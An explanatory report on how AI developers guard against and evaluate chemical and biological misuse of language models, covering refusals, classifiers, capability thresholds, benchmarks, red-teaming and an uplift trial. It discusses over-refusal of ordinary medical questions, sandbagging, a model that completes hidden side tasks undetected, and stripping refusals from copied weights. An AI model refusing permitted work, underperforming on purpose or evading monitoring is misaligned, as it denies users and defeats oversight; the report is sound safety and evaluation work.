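# Limits within language models and external controls against CBRN misuse, and how each is assessed

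## Limits inside a model and controls around it

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developer trains it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the predictions are good. That writing includes scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions, so a general-purpose chatbot learns a good deal of biology and chemistry that nobody set out to teach it. People use this knowledge almost entirely for ordinary purposes, but a small part of it could help someone make a weapon. Several kinds of barrier stand in the way, some of them properties of the model and others controls that people put around it.

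CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and the term covers these weapons and the materials and knowledge behind them. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread disease or use toxins from living things, radiological weapons scatter radioactive material, and nuclear weapons produce nuclear explosions.

Most of the debate about AI and CBRN misuse concerns biology. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), an essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives two reasons for this focus. A virus can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it, while most other weapons have local effects. The materials have also become easier to get, because made-to-order DNA costs less than it did, reagents come in standard kits, and basic laboratory equipment is easy to buy. Anthropic still considers an AI-assisted biological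 attack a low-probability, high-impact event, and says its own staff debate the size of the risk. It also reviewed other developers' safety frameworks, which are policies that tie levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. All the frameworks that the evaluator METR had collected by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

As a result, the evidence is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of an expert review initiated by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, notes that evaluators have given chemical risks less attention than biological ones. Most of what is known about these safeguards comes from biology, and it is often unclear how far it applies to chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

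### Dual use, uplift and tacit knowledge

Knowledge or work that serves both beneficial and harmful ends is *dual use*, a term from export control, where it describes goods with civilian and military uses. For example, a student might ask a chatbot how vaccines are made, an innocent question that any textbook answers. But the makers of a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so if the student keeps asking for more detail, the conversation moves towards knowledge that someone else could misuse.

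Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about the restrictions on its Claude Fable 5 model, also uses live vaccines as an example of dual use. It adds captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from toxic components of snake venom. Dual use makes it hard to sort requests by topic, and sorting them by intent is not much easier, because a person who means harm can describe the work as ordinary research.

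*Uplift* is how much better a person does a task with a model than with the other resources they already have, such as the internet. A model that only repeats what a person could find in a library or with a search engine provides almost no uplift, even if the information is dangerous or the answer sounds expert. The worry is that a model could help with things a search engine does badly, such as picking the reliable account out of a dozen contradictory ones or fixing a procedure that has gone wrong. Researchers measure uplift by comparing a group that has the internet with a group that has both the internet and a model. They can rarely do this with real weapons work, since the study might itself break national security law or a weapons treaty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers often use harmless stand-ins instead, such as culturing low-risk bacteria.

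*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. The student could read everything in print about vaccine production and still fail at it in a laboratory. Anthropic's examples are the subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready and the parts of a protocol that a laboratory's members know but never write down. Many people have counted on the need for tacit knowledge as a serious obstacle to would-be weapon makers. It is unclear how much of an obstacle remains, because models can now supply some of this knowledge and troubleshoot over video and audio while the person works.

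### Four questions to ask of a barrier

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards that are "baked into the model parameters" during development from external ones, which monitor and control the model once people are using it. Any barrier can therefore be classified by whether it lies in the model's parameters or outside them. Three more questions cover most of what this distinction misses: whether someone designed the barrier or it merely happens to hold, whether it still works when someone copies the weights, and whether it weakens as models improve.

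The student's question can run into five different barriers.

- **A capability gap** is something a task requires that a model cannot do, whatever it is asked and however it is set up. An early chatbot that muddles the stages of vaccine manufacture has one.
- **A refusal** is a model's trained behaviour of declining a request that it may be able to fulfil. The model might take the question for something sinister and decline it.
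- **Filtered training data** leaves out selected material so that the model never learns it. If the developer removed papers on dangerous viruses, the student gets a thin answer wherever her question touches them.
- **A classifier** is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a restricted category. It can stop her question before the main model produces a word.
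- **User vetting** means checking who people are before giving them capabilities withheld from the public. The student probably would not qualify. Her professor might.

| Barrier | In the parameters? | Designed? | Survives copying? | Weakens as models improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Yes, as an absence | No | Yes, until someone trains the copy further | Yes |
| Refusal | Yes | Yes | At first; further training can strip it out | Not in itself, but a failure gives away more |
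| Filtered training data | Yes, as an absence | Yes | Yes, with some resistance to tampering | Unclear |
| Classifier | No | Yes | No | Not in itself, but it has to keep pace |
| User vetting | No | Yes | No | No, but a wrong admission gives away more |

The copying column matters because a model's weights are a file. Anyone who has that file, whether the developer published it (a model with *open weights*) or someone stole it, can run the model on their own machines without classifiers or account checks. The copied model has the same gaps and refusals as the original, but the refusals may not last long, since whoever has the file can keep training the model until it stops refusing. A developer that relies on external controls therefore also relies on its ability to keep the weights secure.

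Gaps in a model's knowledge and skills are the barrier to misuse most likely to disappear as models improve. Anthropic reported in 2025 that within a year Claude had gone from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. That barrier was lost as a side effect of making the model better, and without repeated testing nobody would have noticed. Refusals and filters don't automatically weaken in this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks designed to get past safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though still at a relatively high rate.

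Some barriers outside models also hold only by circumstance, such as the price of equipment and the need for tacit knowledge. AI developers control neither, but both affect how much harm a model's answer could lead to.

Not every AI system has something in each row. Some models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose, and biologists use them to predict or design molecules. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that such models have no representation of what a user intends and cannot refuse. Preventing their misuse therefore depends mostly on external controls, which are often missing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had safeguards of any kind. This matters for chatbots too, because developers increasingly connect language models to these tools, which do not refuse harmful requests even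 if the language model does.

### Where the line blurs

Filtering training data is the clearest example of a barrier that falls between the categories, because it creates a capability gap on purpose. A user cannot tell a deliberate gap from an accidental one, since the model lacks the knowledge in both cases. If the chatbot can search the web, it may still find the missing papers and give the user their contents. "Unlearning", in which a developer uses further training to suppress knowledge the model already has, is even closer to refusal, because current methods are often not robust and knowledge that seems to be missing can turn out to be hidden.

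A refusal can also look like a gap in knowledge. Chatbots often say they "can't" help, so the user can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Test scores can hide the same difference. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 on eight sets of biomedical questions and recorded refusals separately from mistakes. With refusals counted as wrong answers, the model scored 79.7% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored between 94% and 96%. Excluding the 222 questions it refused, Fable 5 scored 96.6%.

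Excluding refused questions can inflate a model's score if those questions were the hard ones. Here they mostly were not, since the other three models all correctly answered 215 of the 258 questions that Fable 5 missed or refused. On another set, about rare diseases, Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions and left six answers that could be scored, too few to assess its ability.

It is unclear whether the model itself refused the questions, although Okonkwo and colleagues describe the problem as one of the model's willingness. They could not determine from outside whether a classifier was responsible. Anthropic's documentation described a *fallback*, in which a flagged request goes to a less capable model, yet the system named Fable 5 as the responding model in all 1,945 refusals in the study. The refused questions, many of them textbook anatomy and physiology, also looked nothing like the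 pathogen-design work the documentation gave as an example.

Other accounts make a classifier the more likely explanation. Anthropic wrote that August that it had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Its classifiers check both requests and answers, which would explain why most refusals in one question set came back empty while 39 of the 305 contained clinical reasoning that the system had then withheld. The fallback may have been missing because Okonkwo's team used the programming interface. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged prompts went automatically to a weaker model in Anthropic's own apps, while in other cases the system could refuse them outright. None of this is proof, but an external control probably produced much of what the study counts as refusal.

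The fallback to a weaker model can also confuse evaluators. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the switch appeared in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search for it to know which model they were scoring. An evaluator who missed the switch could take the weaker model's answer for the best the stronger one can do, and so mistake an external control for a gap in the stronger model's capabilities.

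### Three tests for three kinds of barrier

These mix-ups matter because a test that suits one kind of barrier can be useless for another. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how a developer might make a structured argument that an AI system is safe. The types of argument it distinguishes include inability (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), control (it could not do so given the measures around it) and trustworthiness (it behaves well although it could do harm).

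Tests for capability gaps measure whether a model can do a task. Testers have to run them with the safeguards off, since a refusal or a block would hide the ability they are looking for. Anthropic removed Claude's safeguards for its own uplift trials for this reason. A poor result is weak evidence of a gap unless the testers tried hard to get a good one, because a model that explains vaccine production badly when asked once, in one way, may do much better with tools or better instructions.

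Refusal tests measure whether a model will help with a dangerous request, so they must leave its trained behaviour in place. They also need to include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that declined everything, even a student's question about vaccines, would get a perfect score. *BioTIER* (2026) includes both kinds of request. Across 52 models, the rate at which they refused its dangerous questions varied by more than 90 percentage points. The subject matter can't easily explain differences that large, which suggest that developers have made very different choices or put in very different amounts of work. The results also indicate that a model can refuse more high-risk questions without refusing more ordinary biology questions. However, a refusal rate doesn't measure what the model could do if the refusals failed.

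To assess external controls, testers have to find out whether the whole system prevents misuse. This means trying to get past the classifiers and account checks in the product as people actually use it. Testing with a single message is not enough. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it act as an agent, argues that harmful use is unlikely to come from one prompt and would more probably involve many exchanges alternating with laboratory results. Many disguised threats got past the models it tested, in part because the danger could lie in the biological data attached to a request rather than in the request's wording.

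The standard for passing also depends on who the product is for. *BioSecBench-Refusal* would apply different standards to a consumer assistant and a platform for verified scientists. That seems right, because an answer suited to a professor's laboratory account may go further than a student's app should. However, a good result for a whole system may not show which layer blocked the harmful requests. If a classifier caught them all, the test doesn't show whether the model would have refused, which becomes urgent to know once someone copies the weights and can run the model without the classifier.

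Developers used to be able to argue that a model was safe because it was unable to help make weapons. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on this argument and that it would stop working once models crossed dangerous thresholds. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several major developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. By August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. When a model that capable does not answer the student's question about vaccines, it is rarely because the model lacks the knowledge.

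## Capability gaps and the tests that look for them

A developer that argues from inability claims that its model is too weak to help anyone make a weapon. It has to support this claim with a small number of tests, because there are too many dangerous tasks to try them all and carrying out some of them would be a crime. The developer starts with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, what they would be trying to make and what currently stops them. It then picks tasks that stand in for those obstacles, sets a score at which it would start to worry, and compares the model with people who know the field. Finally, somebody has to judge what the scores mean for the threat as a whole. System cards, the documents developers publish with their models, contain pages of test results, which can make this judgement seem less important than it is.

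### Thresholds in the safety frameworks

Developers write their threat models into their safety frameworks as thresholds. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic defines both in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model released with stricter and looser safeguards. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

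CB-2 concerns new weapons. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle to developing one is that very few people know enough to do it. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to replace one of these world-leading specialists, from designing the weapon to deploying it, rather than only to save a specialist some time.

OpenAI rates its models High or Critical in several areas, including biology and chemistry. A commenter on *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, summarizes the two biological levels as helping novices (High) and helping experts (Critical). On that reading, they roughly match Anthropic's two levels.

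Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. To set one, the company traces the main routes by which a model could lead to the harm and identifies the smallest set of capabilities it would need. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. Under *Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger assessment and countermeasures once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical.

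Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind's mention all of CBRN. Each developer has to decide which test results would show that a model can "significantly help" someone, because none of the thresholds is defined as a test score. Careful people could easily disagree about which results are sufficient.

### Question benchmarks

The cheapest tests are sets of difficult questions. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the independent evaluator SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, covers practical problems virologists run into in the lab, and its questions include images. The human baseline is demanding because it comes from scientists answering questions in their own speciality, and they averaged about 22%. Anthropic reports 58% for Mythos 5.1, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives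 about 61% for OpenAI's newest flagship model.

A benchmark like this can support an argument from inability only while models do badly on it. A model that can't work out why an experiment failed is unlikely to rescue a novice's experiment. A good score removes one reason for thinking a model safe, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because answering questions well is very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work.

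Researchers call a benchmark saturated when every new model passes it by a wide margin, so another pass adds almost no information. The word usually means that scores are close to the maximum. VCT scores are not that high, but the test is saturated for the purpose of ruling out danger because new models score well above the experts' average, which was the mark that mattered.

Small differences between the leading models' scores are weak evidence that one is more capable than another. When Anthropic updated its software for running the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), Claude Mythos 5 went from 56% to 59% and Claude Opus 5 from 59% to 55%, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not think the changes reflected any real difference in ability.

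Harder versions of a test can show whether a high score was an artefact. SecureBio's second version of the VCT is more resistant to shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on that version, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of its result. On SecureBio's other question sets, the model did modestly better than its predecessor in one area and worse in two, but it stayed far above the median expert in all of them. SecureBio concluded that the model's biological capabilities were not a distinct step up.

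Anthropic uses two more automated tests for CB-1. The first consists of two long virology tasks in which a model plans a complicated process from beginning to end. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. The second tests whether a model can design DNA orders that would get past the checks DNA manufacturers run. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one target out of ten, and Anthropic requires all ten for even its "low concern" level.

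That result looks like a real capability gap, but Anthropic doesn't rely on it and plans to drop the test. The automatic grader can reject approaches that might work and pass designs that would not function biologically, so neither low nor high scores are reliable evidence of what a model can do.

### How developers stopped saying "the model cannot help"

Until spring 2025, the leading developers said their models lacked dangerous capabilities. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that the developers had not shown this even for the last models they made the claim about, including OpenAI's o3-pro and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

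Anthropic changed its position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections in its framework that included stronger security against theft of the weights and measures to keep the model from helping with certain CBRN weapons tasks. Anthropic explained later that year that the model had done well enough on its tests that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, though the company had not found that Opus 4 was dangerous.

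OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI followed within about three months. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, released in July, as High in biology and chemistry, but wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that "we do not have definitive evidence" of the kind of help the rating describes. In August, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think might have dangerous capabilities, and xAI said the same of Grok 4.

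These announcements reversed the burden of proof. Under the old argument, a developer could release a model without extra protection as long as nobody had shown it to be dangerous, but now it adds protection unless it can show the model to be harmless. Its claim to safety then depends on whether classifiers and other safeguards work. A mistake about the model's abilities does less harm under this arrangement, although safeguards that the model did not need may block legitimate scientists.

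Some developers made neither kind of argument. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what seven companies had published by July of that year. Anthropic had reported more than ten chemical and biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, with human and AI comparisons. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported none for its R1 model. The lack of a report doesn't show whether R1 was dangerous.

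The change also gave developers less reason to find out exactly how capable their models are. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident that a model passes CB-1, and that it has "conservatively" treated recent models as though they do. Where the matching safeguards are already in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but outsiders learn less about how far past the threshold a model has gone. Most of the effort now goes into CB-2, which Anthropic still argues its models do not reach.

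### Design tasks

The CB-2 threshold is about making something new, so tests for it can't consist of questions with known answers. Anthropic uses two tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company. Both rely on unpublished data, so a model can't have learned the answers in training.

In the first, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number for an undisclosed measured property. It has to predict the numbers for further sequences and then design new ones that would score as high as possible. Graders mark the predictions by Spearman correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the sequences with the true ranking, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology.

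Anthropic set two thresholds here. A model passes the first if its average score beats three quarters of the human participants, and the second if its average beats the best of them. Mythos 5.1, given eight attempts, passed the first threshold on both prediction and design. Its predictions also beat those of 90% of participants, and one attempt beat the best participant. Anthropic concluded that the model matches the top performers in that job market on this kind of task.

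The second task uses the protein shells of a harmless virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model is given 1,000 modified shell sequences and estimates how likely each one is to assemble properly. Its score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen working sequence above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Mythos 5.1, using only its own reasoning, did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a specialised model trained on protein sequences. There is no human comparison for this task.

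Mythos 5.1 passed the main marks on both tests. Anthropic still doesn't conclude that it crosses CB-2, because it regards these skills as necessary for designing new biological agents but far from sufficient. The reasoning is sound, but it means the tests could have provided good evidence of a gap only if the model had failed them. Because it passed, Anthropic needs other evidence that a gap exists.

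*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests that OpenAI is trying as other proxies for scientific originality. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to measure whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. EUREKA-Bench has the model invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and graders score each method's novelty separately from its accuracy. The third test measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow with benign organisms the model can carry out on its own. These tests are closer to research than a quiz is, but Bio-Probe's 21 results are very few to base a conclusion on.

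### Expert red-teaming

In capability red-teaming, specialists play the attacker to see how much the model helps them. Anthropic had experts in virology, biosecurity, and chemical and biological defence develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model offered nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, a 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time, and a 3 means its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist. Only a 4 means it offered the rare insight of a world-leading expert, which is the level of help CB-2 concerns.

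The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given a 4 to any model Anthropic has tested. The experts rated most of the scenarios as largely feasible, but they had guided the work themselves, so those ratings reflect their knowledge as well as the model's.

Another exercise, run with Frontier Design Group, came closer to directly testing whether a model can substitute for specialist expertise. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with someone skilled at using language models, and each team had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams did slightly better overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans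 apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

This result counts against the claim that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce expertise. Frontier Design Group interpreted it to mean that the generalists largely overcame the expertise gap in this scenario, and Anthropic agrees. But there are good reasons not to conclude that the model crossed CB-2. The generalists were already trained biologists, and the teams wrote plans that nobody had to carry out. The specialists also kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model had missed, though five teams are too few to say how large that advantage is.

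### Why a low score may not show a gap

Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance. It matters most when a model does badly. Suppose a model scores 40 on a task and the developer would worry at 60. To conclude that the model is safe, the developer has to believe that no one else could get it to score 60. If the model scores 65, the developer needs no such assumption to conclude that it has reached the worrying level on that task.

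Anthropic did much of its testing on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1, trained without the usual safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores. Even this version occasionally refused or did poorly on dual-use biology. It was also an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic suspects that it had some weaknesses to a greater degree than the finished model, so the red-teamers may have worked with a somewhat worse assistant than the one released. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and kept its conclusion, but with modestly less confidence.

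Scores can also depend on how much time and computing power a model gets. In the main version of the RNA task, Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. Anthropic also ran a version with 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so its first scores were not the best it could do. Because the budget and the reports changed together, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

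The user's skill can also limit how much help a model gives. Anthropic admits that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for researchers with a lot of practice. Its science fellows, whom it included in red-teaming for the first time, found they had to draw on their expertise to phrase questions usefully. An attacker might be worse at this, but might also have months to practise.

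A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no instances of it. However, the model was among the best the company has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, so the lack of findings is slightly less reassuring.

### The CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1

In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5, its previous top model, did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes to its policy. The change makes it harder to compare verdicts on models assessed before and after it.

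On 1 September the company announced that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold either. Because the model had passed the automated tests, this conclusion rested mostly on weaknesses that people found while working with it. It recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and it tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it. It accepted whatever framing a user supplied. Its plans were optimistic, and it revised them only when someone objected. It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported what a real paper had found. It also stated guesses about quantities as facts, and some were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

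All of these faults take an expert to notice. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. This is the best argument for the finding, because if a team needs a specialist to use the model safely, the model has not replaced the specialist. The argument is weakened by the fact that developers are trying to train out overconfidence and the lack of pushback. Anthropic reported that better prompts and tools already reduced some of the faults, but that the shortage of ideas and the gaps in knowledge remained even with persistent effort.

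An outside review of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but found the assessment too shallow for more powerful models. Its first objection was to the small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten in all, of whom only three rated the model on chemical weapons. Those three ratings differed about as much as the scale allows without anyone giving a 4, so the chemical half of the verdict has very little support, and a fourth rating could have shifted it in either direction.

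The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had given the model too little computing power on the RNA task. They estimated that its million tokens cost about $50, and valued the human participants' two to three hours at $150 to $250 an hour. They concluded that the participants had between two and ten times the model's resources. This is a fair criticism of the score but probably doesn't affect the verdict, because Anthropic already accepts that the model performs like a top candidate on this task. More computing power might have raised the model's average above the best participant's, but Anthropic could still have said that the skill was not sufficient for CB-2.

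Their last main objection was that no third party had assessed the chemical and biological risk as a whole. Outsiders did contribute to parts of the work. For example, Dyno graded the RNA designs, and independent experts graded the crop exercise. But Anthropic reported a separate assessment by METR of the risks of AI doing AI research, and nothing comparable for weapons. The omission matters more for expert judgments than for a benchmark, because readers can't check an expert's impression of a conversation they aren't allowed to see.

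The verdict had less practical effect than one might expect. Anthropic acted as if it had limited confidence in the gap, giving Mythos 5.1 the same expanded restrictions on dual-use biology that it had chosen for Mythos 5. These go beyond the restrictions on weaker models such as Opus 5.

### The newest models

| Developer | Newest model | Treated as crossed | Treated as not crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
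| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | CB-1, as a precaution | CB-2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | High | Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. As before, they are the same model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the public version, Fable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the system card's account of a new planning exercise. It was larger than September's, with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for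 the plans people had made with Claude Opus 5.5.

The reasons for staying below CB-2 had hardly changed. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how new its ideas were and which technical details mattered. Some of the teams' difficulties came from the software around the model. This is the elicitation problem again, because a better interface might have produced better plans.

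Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic had not said what result would have changed it. He also doubted that this method would detect a sudden improvement before it happened. The first complaint seems right and would be easier to fix. A developer could state before testing that, for example, a feasibility score of 7 from teams without a specialist would count as crossing the threshold. Choosing the number would still take judgement, but the developer could no longer adjust its standard after seeing the results.

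OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol on 17 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company rates both as High in biology and chemistry, one step below the Critical rating it gives them in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for the High and Critical biological levels.

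Astra also had the kind of outside testing that the reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found missing. SecureBio received access on 26 October, including to a version without biological safeguards, and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the version without safeguards achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance. An outside evaluator can evidently do substantial work in under three weeks, although testing a model's abilities is a smaller job than judging a developer's whole case about risk.

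Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Its August 2025 statement was about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a much older model, and it is uncertain which CBRN levels the company considers Gemini 4 to have reached. It would be surprising if the company now thought Gemini 4 less capable of helping with weapons than a weaker model it was already unwilling to vouch for.

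## Trials of whether models help beginners do biology

Benchmarks and red-teaming measure what a model can produce, but someone who wants a weapon would still have to act on the output. In January 2024, two studies compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research organisation, had participants plan a biological attack and found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave planning tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

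The models in both studies were weak by today's standards. RAND's participants also used models with their normal safeguards, so its result may partly reflect refusals rather than gaps in the models' knowledge. OpenAI supplied a research version with looser safeguards. The larger limitation is that participants only wrote plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most public studies with human participants had tested planning or looking things up, and that the few conducted in a laboratory were short or had at most ten participants.

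### How an uplift trial works

These trials use a method from medicine. Researchers recruit people, give some of them access to a model, set everyone the same task and count how many in each group succeed.

A trial has to assign access to the model at random. If participants could choose, the more confident ones might pick the model more often, and the trial would credit the model with successes they would have had without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in ways that nobody measured.

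The people without the model, called the control group, keep the internet. Otherwise the trial would credit the model with everything on Wikipedia.

Researchers also define success before they see any results, ideally in a public registration. A trial with several tasks produces dozens of measurements, and a team that could choose among them afterwards would nearly always find one that made the model look helpful, or one that made it look useless. Researchers should blind the scorers, meaning keep them from knowing which group the work came from, because a scorer who expects the model to help may be generous with a borderline sample. They can't blind the participants, who know whether they have a chatbot, and that knowledge may change how hard they try.

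### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. It recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About half studied a biological subject, so not all of them were new to biology. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

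The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up task in measuring small volumes of liquid and a final task in measuring RNA. They got a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones.

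An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind model without safety classifiers, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial therefore measured how much help the models could add, not how well classifiers would have blocked that help. For the second group, Active Site blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone received the same four-hour training in using language models before the assignment, and nobody could message or email for help.

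The scoring was unusually well blinded. Participants worked under pseudonyms, and two couriers with no part in the analysis shuffled samples from both groups together before passing them on. After the trial had ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the passing threshold for the virus task because it had been too high for the amount of material they had supplied. They didn't yet know who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen a threshold that favoured one of them.

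The registered main outcome was completion of all three core tasks. Four people with models and five people without them completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
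| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant when the analysis includes everyone. Growing cells came closest, and the model group also succeeded at it about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the model group led 80% to 63% on that task, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). But this analysis leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

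### What four successes against five can show

The main result supports a weaker claim than "models didn't help", which is how it is often summarised. With models, 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of these rates, called the risk ratio, is 0.79, so people with models succeeded about four fifths as often.

That ratio depends on nine people. If one more person with a model had succeeded, it would have been 0.99, and with two more it would have been 1.18. With those two extra successes and one fewer in the internet group, it would have been 1.48, and the trial might have been reported as showing that AI makes beginners about 50% better at building viruses.

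The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If we use the internet group's 6.6% as the baseline, that range corresponds to success rates of about 1.6% to 17% with a model. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters to models more than doubling them.

Hong and colleagues also report a P value of 0.759. If models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The main outcome therefore provides no evidence of a benefit, but this doesn't mean there is a 76% probability that models have no benefit.

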